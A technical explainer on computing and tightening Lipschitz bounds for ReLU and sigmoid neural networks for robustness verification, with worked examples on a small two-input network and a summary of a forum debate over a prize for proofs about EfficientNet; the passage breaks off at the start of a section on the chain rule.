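# Bounding the Lipschitz constant of sigmoid and ReLU networks for verification

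## What a Lipschitz bound is and what a verifier does with it

The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how fast the function can change. If the constant is 3, then moving the input by some distance, from any starting point and in any direction, moves the output by at most three times that distance. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz and is used throughout mathematical analysis, for instance to prove that a differential equation has exactly one solution from a given starting point.

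A neural network's possible inputs usually form a continuum, so nobody can test them all, and a network that classifies a photograph correctly may get it wrong after a change to the pixels too small to see. A verifier is a program that tries to rule out such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, by proving that a given property of the network holds at every input in a given region. With a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the network's output can change, the verifier can evaluate the network at one input and draw a conclusion about all the inputs nearby. Computing the exact limit is slow for all but small networks, so verifiers mostly use numbers that provably lie at or above it, though the ones that are quick to compute are often far too large.

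### The networks

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines a feedforward network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function to the result. The number that goes into an activation function is called its pre-activation.

Two activation functions matter most for what follows. The ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, which makes it a common last step when the output should be a probability. The pre-activation of a sigmoid has a name of its own, the logit. (Many writers also use "logits" for the raw class scores of a classifier; "scores" is the less ambiguous word for those.)

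A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2).$$

The first layer has weights $(4, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ and no biases. The second layer adds the two ReLU outputs with weights 1 and 2.

### The constant and its norms

Describing how fast a function changes requires a way to measure the size of a change, and a norm does this by assigning a single number to a vector. The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length. The max norm is the largest entry in absolute value, and it is popular in verification because it is easy to interpret. If a change to the input has max norm at most 0.1, each entry moves up or down by at most 0.1, independently of the others. The inputs within that distance of a given point form a box.

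Now fix a norm for the inputs, a norm for the outputs, and a region $X$ of inputs. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ on $X$ is

$$L(f, X) = \sup_{x \neq y \in X} \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert}{\lVert x - y \rVert},$$

where the supremum is the least number that none of the ratios exceeds. Put differently, it is the smallest $L$ for which the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. A Lipschitz bound is any number that provably is at least as large as this constant. Usage varies, and some papers call every valid $L$ "a Lipschitz constant".

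The constant is global when $X$ is the whole input space and local when $X$ is a smaller region, such as a box around one photograph. Splittgerber (2026) warns in *ExLipBaB* that the local constant is different from local Lipschitz continuity, an older notion that only requires some finite constant near each point. The function $x^2$ is locally Lipschitz continuous but has no global constant, because its slope grows in magnitude without bound. A local constant never exceeds the global one and is often much smaller. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) focuses on max-norm boxes for this reason, describing global bounds as typically too loose to capture how a network behaves.

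### From pairs of points to slopes

The constant is easier to study through derivatives, since nobody can compare all pairs of points. The Jacobian $J$ of $f$ at $x$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. If $f$ has one output, $J$ has a single row, the gradient. A small step $v$ changes the output by about $Jv$, so the greatest amplification at $x$ is the norm of $J$, which is the largest size of $Jv$ over all steps $v$ of size 1.

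For one output and the max norm on the inputs, the norm of the Jacobian is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because the worst $v$ has entries of $+1$ or $-1$ that match the gradient's signs. This sum is the dual norm of the max norm. If there are several outputs, also measured in the max norm, the norm of the Jacobian is the largest such sum in any row.

For a smooth function on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of the Jacobian in the region, or the supremum if no point attains it. The proof has two halves:

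- Go from $x$ to $y$ in a straight line. The total change in $f$ is the sum of the small changes along the way, and none of these exceeds the largest norm times the length of the small step. So the constant is no larger than the largest norm.
- Go to a point where the norm is close to its largest value and take a very short step in the worst direction. The ratio in the definition then comes just as close. So the constant is no smaller either.

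The ReLU has a kink at 0, so a ReLU network usually has no Jacobian where a pre-activation crosses 0. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, extended the theorem to all Lipschitz continuous functions, with any number of outputs and any choice of norms, by using Frank Clarke's substitute for the Jacobian. The Clarke Jacobian at $x$ is the set of all limits of ordinary Jacobians at differentiable points approaching $x$, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Where the function is smooth, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of $\lVert G \rVert$ over all matrices $G$ in the Clarke Jacobians at points in the region.

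The small network shows why the averages belong in the set. At the point $(1, 1)$ the second pre-activation is 0. The gradient is $(4, -1)$ on one side of the kink and $(2, 1)$ on the other, and the Clarke Jacobian is the line segment between these two vectors, endpoints included. Along the line from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, $f$ falls from 4 to 3 at $(1, 1)$ and then rises back to 4, so the net change is 0. If $f$ were smooth, then by the mean value theorem there would be a point on the way where its slope in the $x_2$ direction is 0. The slope is $-1$ before the kink and $+1$ after it, but the Clarke Jacobian at the kink contains the average of the two gradients, $(3, 0)$, whose $x_2$ component is 0. Clarke's version of the mean value theorem guarantees that a vector accounting for the net change in this way exists for any Lipschitz continuous function with a single output. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*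 (2025) uses this theorem in one of its proofs about local bounds.

For the maximum itself the averages make no difference, since an average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest of them. A calculation can therefore ignore the kinks and look only at points where the ordinary Jacobian exists. (Automatic differentiation software can return a wrong matrix exactly at a kink.)

Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for any open region, but their proof uses the segment from $x$ to $y$, so the region must contain that segment, as a convex region always does. Otherwise the equality can fail. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ is 0 up to $x = 1$, rises to 1 at $x = 2$ and stays there. Its slope is 0 throughout the intervals $(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$, but its Lipschitz constant on their union is 1, because points just over 1 apart have values 0 and 1. This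 problem does not arise in the usual applications, where the region is a box and therefore convex.

### The true values for the small network

Each ReLU in a network is either active (positive pre-activation) or inactive, so the network has a finite number of activation patterns, such as four for two ReLUs. As long as the pattern stays fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The Lipschitz constant is the largest matrix norm over these linear pieces, a fact Splittgerber uses for every piecewise linear network.

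| Active ReLUs | Where | $f(x)$ | Gradient | Sum of absolute entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | $x_1 < x_2 < 4x_1$ | $2x_1 + x_2$ | $(2, 1)$ | 3 |
| first only | $x_2 < x_1$ and $x_2 < 4x_1$ | $4x_1 - x_2$ | $(4, -1)$ | 5 |
| second only | $x_2 > x_1$ and $x_2 > 4x_1$ | $-2x_1 + 2x_2$ | $(-2, 2)$ | 4 |
| neither | $4x_1 < x_2 < x_1$ | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |

The global constant in the max norm is therefore 5. The network reaches it from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, -1)$, where each input changes by 1 and $f$ rises from 4 to 9. In the Euclidean norm the constant is $\sqrt{17}$, about 4.12, so a Lipschitz constant means little unless its norms are given.

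On the box where $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ is between 1 and 1.2, the first pre-activation stays between 0.4 and 1.4, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. Both ReLUs are active throughout the box, so $f$ is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the local constant is 3. A network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ activation patterns, so listing them soon becomes impractical as $n$ grows.

### Why sampling cannot give an upper bound

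Computing the Jacobian at many random inputs and keeping the largest norm gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because by the theorem each norm is at most the true constant. Sampling more inputs cannot guarantee an upper bound. Splittgerber uses the lower bound as a starting point for an exact search.

On a different box, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0.99 and 1.99, the small network's steepest region, where $x_2 < x_1$, is a triangle in one corner that covers only 0.005% of the area. A thousand random points will all miss this triangle with a probability of about 95%. If they do, the largest norm among them will almost certainly be 4, although the Lipschitz constant is 5.

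Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to improve the estimate with a method called CLEVER, which fits a statistical model of extreme values to the sampled gradient norms and extrapolates to the largest one. The result can be above or below the true constant. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample in which a staircase function, with flat steps joined by narrow ramps, is inserted into the network. If the ramps take up a share $\delta$ of the input range and the staircase has an average slope of 1, its slope is $1/\delta$ on the ramps and 0 everywhere else. Narrower ramps are steeper and less likely to be sampled. If $\delta$ is one in a million, the true constant is a million, but a thousand samples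 will all show a slope of 0 about 99.9% of the time.

The staircase is contrived, but Goodfellow points out that sigmoids can produce a similar effect by accident. Far from 0, they become so flat that a computer rounds their slope to exactly 0. Weng and colleagues found that CLEVER scores agreed with the results of strong attacks on large image classifiers, so the estimate may still be a useful guide, though it can't serve as a proof.

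Better statistical methods still can't produce an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from samples alone. In *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, Keslin (2026) considers functions that can be observed only through noisy simulations, and notes that an upper bound can't be estimated while some inputs are unsampled, because the constant is a supremum over the whole space. Keslin instead constructs a lower confidence bound that approaches the true constant as samples accumulate. An upper bound requires some knowledge of the function between the samples, which a neural network verifier has because it has the weights.

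### The margin certificate

Suppose a classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. At the input $x_0$ the correct class $c$ leads a rival $j$ by a margin $m$. Let $g$ be the difference of the two scores, so that $g(x_0) = m$, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz bound for $g$. After a change $\delta$ to the input,

$$g(x_0 + \delta) \;\geq\; m - L\,\lVert \delta \rVert,$$

and the right-hand side is positive as long as $\lVert \delta \rVert < m/L$. No smaller change can let the rival overtake. With several rivals, the verifier computes $m/L$ for each and keeps the smallest value, as in the theorem of Weng and colleagues. This is the certified radius. An attack gives information from the other side: an adversarial example at distance 0.3 proves that the true radius is no more than 0.3. For a two-class network that ends in a single sigmoid, the logit can take the place of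 $g$, because the sigmoid exceeds 1/2 exactly when its logit is positive.

The radius $m/L$ is valid only if $L$ bounds the difference of the scores. If $L$ bounds the whole vector of scores in the max norm, the leading score could fall by $L\lVert\delta\rVert$ while the rival's rises by as much, so the certified radius drops to $m/(2L)$. Luo and colleagues give the general version, in which the factor 2 becomes $\sqrt{2}$ for the Euclidean norm. When scores move together, using the joint constant can shrink the radius by much more than a factor of 2. For example, the scores $11x_1$ and $10x_1$ have a joint constant of 11, but their difference has a constant of 1, so the joint constant certifies a radius of $m/22$ and the difference certifies $m$.

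A looser bound gives a smaller certified radius. Suppose $f$ is the score of the correct class and the rival class has a fixed score of 1.8. At $(0.5, 1.1)$, the centre of the first box, $f$ is 2.1, so the margin is 0.3. Dividing the margin by the local constant 3 gives a certified radius of 0.1, which reaches the edge of the box. No larger radius would be correct, because the two scores tie at the corner $(0.4, 1)$. The global constant 5 gives a radius of only 0.06, and a local bound of 6, twice the true value, gives 0.05.

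Doubling $L$ halves the radius. The certificate for 0.05 is correct, and a verifier that uses it remains sound, meaning that it never certifies a false statement. But the bound is not tight (close to the true value), so the verifier proves less. Halving the radius of a two-dimensional box leaves three quarters of its area without a proof. With $n$ inputs, the uncovered share of the volume is $1 - 2^{-n}$, which is nearly everything for an image. Underestimating $L$ can make the verifier unsound. A supposed bound of 2 would give a box of radius 0.15, which contains the point $(0.38, 0.98)$, where $f$ is 1.74 and the rival wins.

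Another limitation of local bounds is that they hold only inside their region, so Weng and colleagues cap the certified radius at the radius of the region. If the rival's score is lowered to 1.5, the margin is 0.6. The local constant 3 would give a radius of 0.2, but it covers changes only up to 0.1, so the certified radius is 0.1. The cruder global constant gives a larger radius, 0.12. The verifier can enlarge the box and compute a new bound. The local constant stays at 3 until the box reaches 0.18 in each direction. Beyond that, one corner enters the region with gradient $(-2, 2)$, the constant jumps to 4, and $0.6/4$ is only 0.15. So the best certificate of this kind is 0.18, although the true radius is 0.2. The steep corner doesn't change the decision, since $f$ is about 2 there, but it still raises the Lipschitz constant, which doesn't depend on where in the box the slope occurs.

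## Multiplying the bounds of the layers

The quickest way to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. Suppose a function $h$ amplifies changes in its input by a factor of at most $L(h)$, and a function $g$ amplifies changes in the output of $h$ by a factor of at most $L(g)$. Applying $h$ and then $g$ amplifies changes by a factor of at most $L(g)\,L(h)$. A network is a sequence of such functions, so repeating this argument for each layer gives a bound for the network.

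The linear part of a layer sends $x$ to $Wx + b$. The biases cancel in the difference between the outputs at $x$ and $y$, which leaves $W(x - y)$, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly the norm of the matrix $W$. In the max norm, this is again the largest row sum of absolute entries. In the Euclidean norm, it is the largest singular value of $W$, also known as the spectral norm.

An activation function works on each neuron separately, so its constant is its steepest slope. This is 1 for a ReLU and 1/4 for a sigmoid, which is steepest where its logit is 0. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_d$ and activation functions $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_{d-1}$ between them, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) derives

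$$L(f) \;\leq\; \prod_{i=1}^{d} \lVert W_i \rVert \;\prod_{i=1}^{d-1} L(\rho_i)$$

for every $p$-norm, a family that includes the max norm and the Euclidean norm. This is the layer product bound. It is a global bound, and computing it takes only the weights.

The idea goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that made adversarial examples widely known. After finding such examples for several image classifiers, Szegedy and colleagues multiplied layer bounds to measure how unstable such a network could be. They showed that a ReLU layer with weight matrix $W$ has the bound $\lVert W \rVert$ and that max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each patch of an image, has the bound 1. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the image, and its full matrix can be very large, so they computed its norm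 with a Fourier transform.

For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the bounds of the eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. With a bound that large, a lead of 10 points over the nearest rival class certifies a Euclidean radius of less than 0.00001. Szegedy and colleagues stated that a small bound rules out adversarial examples but a large one does not show that they exist, and they suggested penalising the layer bounds during training. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still give the product of spectral norms as the standard bound for feedforward networks.

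### Why the product is too large

In the small network, the rows of the first weight matrix have absolute sums of 5 and 2, so the norm of the first layer is 5. The second layer has the single row $(1, 2)$, with norm 3. The ReLUs contribute a factor of 1, and the layer product bound is 15, three times the true constant of 5. Dividing the earlier margin of 0.3 by 15 gives a certified radius of 0.02, where the true global constant gives 0.06. (A sigmoid after the output would reduce the bound to 15/4 and the true constant to 5/4, which leaves the ratio at 3.)

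Much of the excess arises because multiplying norms assumes that every layer receives the direction that is worst for it, even if the layer before cannot produce that direction. The first layer reaches its norm of 5 on the step $(1, -1)$, which raises the first pre-activation by 5 and lowers the second by 2. The second layer reaches its norm of 3 only when both hidden neurons change by the same amount. If both changed by 5, the output could change by $5 + 2 \cdot 5 = 15$, but no input step of size 1 changes the second neuron by more than 2.

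With the right limit for each neuron, the total would be $5 + 2 \cdot 2 = 9$, which is still too large because it adds the effects of both neurons at full strength. The step $(1, -1)$ moves the two pre-activations in opposite directions. If both neurons are active, their effects nearly cancel and the output changes by $5 - 4 = 1$. If only the first is active, the output changes by 5. To get 9, the second ReLU's output would have to rise when its input falls. This can't happen because a ReLU's slope is always 0 or 1, but the bound uses only its Lipschitz constant of 1, which also allows a slope of $-1$.

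In wide networks with random weights, the worst directions of the layers rarely line up. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, with high probability, the hidden layers of such a network together change the length of a given vector by a factor between 1/2 and $e$ (about 2.7), if the width is large enough relative to the square of the depth. Under the usual random initialisation for ReLU networks, each hidden weight matrix has a spectral norm near $2\sqrt{2}$, so the product of the norms over ten layers is about 33,000. The gap between 2.7 and 33,000 is not all looseness in the product bound, because the Lipschitz constant depends on the worst direction at the worst input, and a given vector and input are usually neither. Still, a vector that grows at most 2.7-fold over ten layers is far from meeting the worst case in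 every layer.

The excess also multiplies from layer to layer. Suppose we feed the small network's output into a second copy as $x_1$ and set $x_2$ to 0. (A ReLU in between changes nothing, because $f$ is never negative.) For $y \geq 0$ the second copy computes $f(y, 0) = 4y$, so the pair computes $4f(x)$ and has a Lipschitz constant of 20. The layer product bound is $15 \cdot 15 = 225$, more than 11 times too large. For ten copies in a row, the bound is about 440,000 times too large.

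Trained networks behave similarly. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a layer-by-layer estimate of about 2,500 for the convolutional part of AlexNet and nearly $10^{13}$ for that of the much deeper GoogleNet, while the largest ratio in a sample of inputs was below 0.05 for both. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the product the "trivial bound" and says it is loose for networks with unconstrained weights, so training under a suitable constraint might still tighten it.

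A verifier that only needs a local bound can tighten the product of layer bounds by leaving out neurons that stay inactive near the input. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, start from an input and a radius and compute the highest value each pre-activation in the first layer can reach. If that value is negative, the neuron is off throughout the region, so they set its row of the weight matrix to zero and take the norm of what remains. This norm times the radius bounds how far the layer's output can move, and that bound becomes the radius for the next layer. On AlexNet and two smaller networks, the method gave tighter bounds than the product of spectral norms, especially for small changes to the input.

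This helps more in some regions than in others. In the box of radius 0.1 around $(1, 0)$, the second neuron of the small network is always off. Deleting it from both layers gives a bound of $5 \cdot 1 = 5$, which is exact. In the box around $(0.5, 1.1)$ from the previous section, both neurons are always on, so there is nothing to delete, and the bound stays at 15 although the local constant is 3.

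### Weighted norms

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) wanted tighter global bounds that were still quick to compute. They were verifying neural networks that control systems with random disturbances, using a procedure that alternates between training and checking. The small network $f$ is an example from their paper. They measure changes in the 1-norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The corresponding norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values. The plain product for $f$ is then $5 \cdot 2 = 10$, while the true constant is 4, the largest absolute entry in any of the gradients.

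In the 1-norm, a unit step in $x_1$ changes the two hidden neurons by 4 and 1, a total of 5. The second layer's factor of 2 comes from the second hidden neuron, which contributes only 1 of those 5 units. The first neuron contributes the other 4, but each unit of change there affects the output half as much. A weighted 1-norm, $\sum_i w_i |x_i|$ with positive weights $w_i$, can account for this by counting changes in the first neuron at half their size.

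Their algorithm chooses the weights for every layer, starting from the output:

1. Give each output neuron a weight of 1.
2. For each neuron that feeds into the current layer, take the absolute values of its connections into that layer, multiply each by the weight of the neuron at the other end, and add them up.
3. The largest of these sums is the layer's bound, $K$.
4. Divide all the sums by $K$ to get the weights of the neurons feeding in. Move one layer back and repeat from step 2 until the inputs have weights.
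5. Multiply the values of $K$ from all the layers.

For $f$, the connections from the hidden neurons to the output give sums of 1 and 2, so $K = 2$ for this layer and the hidden weights are 1/2 and 1. The sums for the inputs are $\tfrac12 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1.5$, so $K = 3$ for the first layer. The bound is $3 \cdot 2 = 6$ instead of 10. The inputs get weights of 1 and 1/2, and since neither exceeds 1, the bound also holds for the ordinary 1-norm. Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights in the hidden layers and on the inputs gives a smaller product. The algorithm passes over the weight matrices once, so it takes about as much work as the plain product.

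The same idea works in the max norm, but it works better starting from the inputs. Rescaling the hidden neurons by their effect on the output reduces the bound for $f$ only from 15 to 10. Starting from the inputs, we measure each hidden neuron's change relative to the most it can change. For an input step of size 1, these limits are 5 and 2, the row sums of the first matrix, so the output can change by at most $1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 2 = 9$. In a deeper network, the limits of each layer serve as the input sizes for the next.

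Either way, the final result is the norm of a single matrix, the product of all the weight matrices after every minus sign has been dropped. For $f$ this is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a largest entry of 6 for the 1-norm and a sum of 9 for the max norm. Weighted norms therefore take full account of how large the connections are, but none of their signs. If a ReLU network has no negative weights, nothing can cancel, and the bound is exact as long as some input activates all the neurons at once. Trained networks normally have weights of both signs.

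### Splitting the ReLU

Another repair keeps some of the signs. A ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 |z|.$$

For a network with one hidden layer and weight matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, this splits the whole function in two. Leaving out the biases, which do not affect the result,

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 A_2 A_1 x + \tfrac12 A_2 |A_1 x|.$$

The first term is linear, so its constant is half the norm of the product $A_2 A_1$, and positive and negative weights can cancel before anyone takes a norm. Only the second term needs the layer product bound. The result is

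$$L(f) \;\leq\; \tfrac12 \bigl( \lVert A_2 A_1 \rVert + \lVert A_2 \rVert \, \lVert A_1 \rVert \bigr).$$

For the small network, $A_2 A_1 = (2, 1)$, which has norm 3 in the max norm. The bound is $(3 + 15)/2 = 9$, the same as with weighted norms. Combining the two repairs, by replacing the 15 with the weighted bound of 9, gives $(3 + 9)/2 = 6$.

| Bound for the small network | Max norm | 1-norm |
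|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 15 | 10 |
| Weighted norms | 9 | 6 |
| Split ReLU | 9 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 4 |
| True constant | 5 | 4 |

The figures for the 1-norm come from Badings and colleagues, apart from the true constant. Using both repairs gives the true constant for the 1-norm but not for the max norm. The steepest gradient of $f$ is $(4, -1)$, the average of $(2, 1)$ from the linear term and $(6, -3)$ from the absolute values. For the max norm, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The two vectors have sizes 3 and 9, which average 6, but the true size is 5 because their second entries have opposite signs and partly cancel when the vectors are averaged. For the 1-norm, the size is the largest absolute value among the entries. This comes from the first entry in both vectors, 2 and 6, so nothing cancels and the average of 4 is correct.

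The splitting idea comes from Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*. They call an activation function $\alpha$-averaged if it equals $(1 - \alpha)$ times the identity plus $\alpha$ times some function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A ReLU has $\alpha = 1/2$. With three weight matrices there are two layers of ReLUs to split, which gives four terms:

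$$\tfrac14 \bigl( \lVert W_3 W_2 W_1 \rVert + \lVert W_3 W_2 \rVert \lVert W_1 \rVert + \lVert W_3 \rVert \lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert + \lVert W_3 \rVert \lVert W_2 \rVert \lVert W_1 \rVert \bigr).$$

The number of terms doubles with each further layer. But the terms for $n$ layers contain only $n(n+1)/2$ different matrix products, so a program can compute each product's norm once and build up the sum recursively.

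Combettes and Pesquet tried the formula on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. The resulting bound was 67% of the layer product bound on average and 51% in the best case. They also computed a tighter bound by taking the largest norm over all activation patterns, which averaged 45% of the layer product bound. For the small network, this method gives exactly 5. In general, its bound can still be too large because some patterns may not occur for any input. The number of patterns also grows quickly, and the 16 hidden neurons of the random networks already have 65,536.

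Badings and colleagues assign a constant of 1 to every activation function, including the sigmoid. This is sound, but it makes the bound larger than necessary by a factor of 4 for each layer of sigmoids. The slope of a sigmoid lies between 0 and 1/4, so the sigmoid equals $z/8$ plus a remainder whose slope is at most 1/8 in absolute value. For one hidden layer of sigmoids, the factor of 1/2 in front of the bracket then becomes 1/8.

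### The EfficientNet prize

In 2021, commenters on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, argued about whether bounds like these count as proofs about real networks. The argument took place under the post "Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions". One commenter, who had worked on software verification before joining the AI company Anthropic, doubted that theorem proving could make advanced AI safe and offered $1,000 for solving a problem meant to be far easier.

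The problem concerned an EfficientNet model, from a family of image classifiers made by Google, that had at least 99% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Entrants had to prove before 2023 how much the probability of a class can change between two images that differ only in the last bit of one pixel, without running the model or doing an equivalent computation. They could train their own model or set the weights by hand, as long as they kept the standard architecture.

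Another commenter replied that image models are Lipschitz, so an upper bound could be computed from the weight matrices, ignoring the ReLUs, and that tighter techniques probably existed. The sponsor was willing to pay for a checkable proof of this for the actual architecture, but only if it covered floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers computers use, rather than real numbers. The other side did not think the difference mattered much. The sponsor called the difference the crux of the disagreement, citing underflow, overflow and similar failures, and wanted a machine-checkable proof for at least the tricky numerical parts. When asked whether only the exact maximum would qualify, the sponsor offered half the prize for a non-trivial bound.

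Computing the layer product bound doesn't require running the model, so it fits the rules, but we can't ignore EfficientNet's activation functions as we could ReLUs. EfficientNet uses swish, $z\,\sigma(z)$. Combettes and Pesquet scale swish by 10/11 to keep its slope at or below 1, so each layer of unscaled swishes multiplies the bound by up to 1.1. EfficientNet also multiplies some signals together, and the slope of a product depends on the size of the signals, so the bound requires limits on their values in addition to the weights.

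Getting a non-trivial bound is harder still. Flipping the last bit of a pixel changes its value by 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. A Lipschitz bound of 255 or more for the probability therefore proves only that the probability changes by at most 1, which is true of any probability, so products in the thousands or trillions would be useless here. An entrant might have got below 255 by training a network with small layer norms, which the rules allowed, but nobody in the thread did the calculation.

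A commenter named Maxwell made the most concrete proposal, which was meant to make the answer exactly 0. The first convolution would copy the image, multiplied by $2^{-149}$, the smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format. Pixel values of 127 or less, out of 255, are below half of full brightness and would round to 0, while values of 128 or more would round to $2^{-149}$. A normalisation step would then divide by $2^{-49}$ and multiply by $2^{100}$, turning every pixel into exactly 0 or 1. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so changing the last bit never moves a pixel across the threshold. The rest of the network would therefore receive the same image and give the same probabilities. Maxwell had checked the rounding on a computer and expected digits in pure black and white to be easy enough for 99% accuracy.

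This trick supports the sponsor's point about floating-point numbers. In exact arithmetic the three factors multiply to 1, so these steps would leave the image unchanged and have a Lipschitz constant of 1. On a computer, raising a pixel from 127 to 128 changes the result from 0 to 1, which is 255 times the change in the input. A bound computed from the weight matrices would therefore be false for the program that runs. The weights are contrived, and rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually far smaller.

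Maxwell also dismissed attempts to compute the maximum change using derivatives, partly because a one-bit change is not infinitesimal. In exact arithmetic, that objection is wrong because a Lipschitz bound covers steps of any length.

The sponsor accepted the assumptions and promised to pay if the scheme worked, but called it very unlike any safety proof that matters. Maxwell agreed to write the code if nobody came up with anything better, and someone warned in reply that an experimental demonstration would not be enough. Maxwell's later comments on the site included no code, and the thread ended without a finished proof or a payout.

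## The slope of a sigmoid, limits on its logit, and symbolic differentiation

The layer product bound uses a slope of 1/4 for every sigmoid. But a sigmoid is that steep only where its logit is 0, and it is almost flat a few units to either side. A verifier that has proved limits on the logit can use the steepest slope within those limits instead.

To find the slope, write $s$ for the sigmoid's value at the logit $z$. Differentiating $1/(1+e^{-z})$ gives

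$$\sigma'(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} \cdot \frac{e^{-z}}{1+e^{-z}} = s(1-s),$$

since the second fraction is $1-s$. The product equals $\tfrac14 - (s-\tfrac12)^2$, so it peaks at 1/4 when $s = 1/2$, which happens at logit 0. Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025), in *The Sigmoid Function and the Universal Approximation Theorem*, proved both facts in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. They also proved that the slope rises as the logit increases towards 0 and falls as it increases beyond 0. For a logit in the interval $[l, u]$, the largest slope is therefore

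$$\max_{l \le z \le u} \sigma'(z) = \begin{cases} 1/4 & \text{if } l \le 0 \le u, \\ \sigma'(l) & \text{if } l > 0, \\ \sigma'(u) & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

In words, it is 1/4 if the interval contains 0, and otherwise the slope at the end nearer to 0.

| Logit interval | Largest slope | Share of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| $[2, 3]$ | 0.105 | 42% |
| $[6, 8]$ | 0.0025 | 1% |
| $[-1, 5]$ | 0.25 | 100% |

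If the logit's interval excludes 0, the bound on the slope depends only on the end nearer to 0, so $[2, 300]$ gives the same bound as $[2, 3]$. But a wide interval usually contains 0, and then the rule gives no gain, even if nearly all of the interval lies far from 0. To halve the bound, the near end must be at least 1.76 from 0. The gain therefore depends on how tightly the verifier can bound the logits, usually with the interval arithmetic of the next section.

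Rounding can also make the rule unsound. At logit 40, standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds $s$ to exactly 1, so $s(1-s)$ evaluates to 0, below the true slope. Computing the slope as $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, which is equal in exact arithmetic, avoids this particular failure.

### A sigmoid on the small network

Suppose the small network $f$ outputs a logit, so that $\sigma(f(x))$ is a probability. On the box where $x_1$ is between 1 and 2 and $x_2$ is between 0 and 0.5, the second ReLU is always off. So $f(x) = 4x_1 - x_2$, with a local Lipschitz constant of 5, and the logit lies in $[3.5, 8]$. The sigmoid's steepest slope on that interval is $\sigma'(3.5) = 0.0285$, which gives a Lipschitz bound of $5 \times 0.0285 = 0.142$ for the probability.

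The global bounds for the layers give $15 \times 0.25 = 3.75$, about 26 times the bound of 0.142. A factor of 3 comes from the looser bound on $f$ and a factor of nearly 9 from the sigmoid. Any two points in this box are at most 1 apart in the max norm, so the smaller bound proves that the probability changes by at most 0.142 within the box. The bound of 3.75 adds no information here, because a probability can never change by more than 1.

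In this example 0.142 is also the true local constant, because the sigmoid is steepest at the corner $(1, 0.5)$ and the gradient of $f$ is the same everywhere in the box. If the sigmoid and the network were steepest at different inputs, multiplying the two maxima would overestimate the constant.

The margin certificate for a two-class network depends only on the logit, but the sigmoid's slope matters if the property concerns the probability itself or if the network has sigmoids in its hidden layers.

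Limits on the pre-activation also help with ReLUs, as in Avant and Morgansen's method of leaving out inactive neurons. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea during training, deleting the weight-matrix rows and columns of inactive neurons separately for each training image. Huang, Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting bound never exceeds the product of the full matrices' spectral norms. Because a ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, they also capped each one at a learned threshold, which makes it flat for large inputs too. With a training penalty on neurons that could still vary, they deleted more than 45% of the rows and columns.

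### The chain rule as a formula to bound

Consider a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids and a single output,

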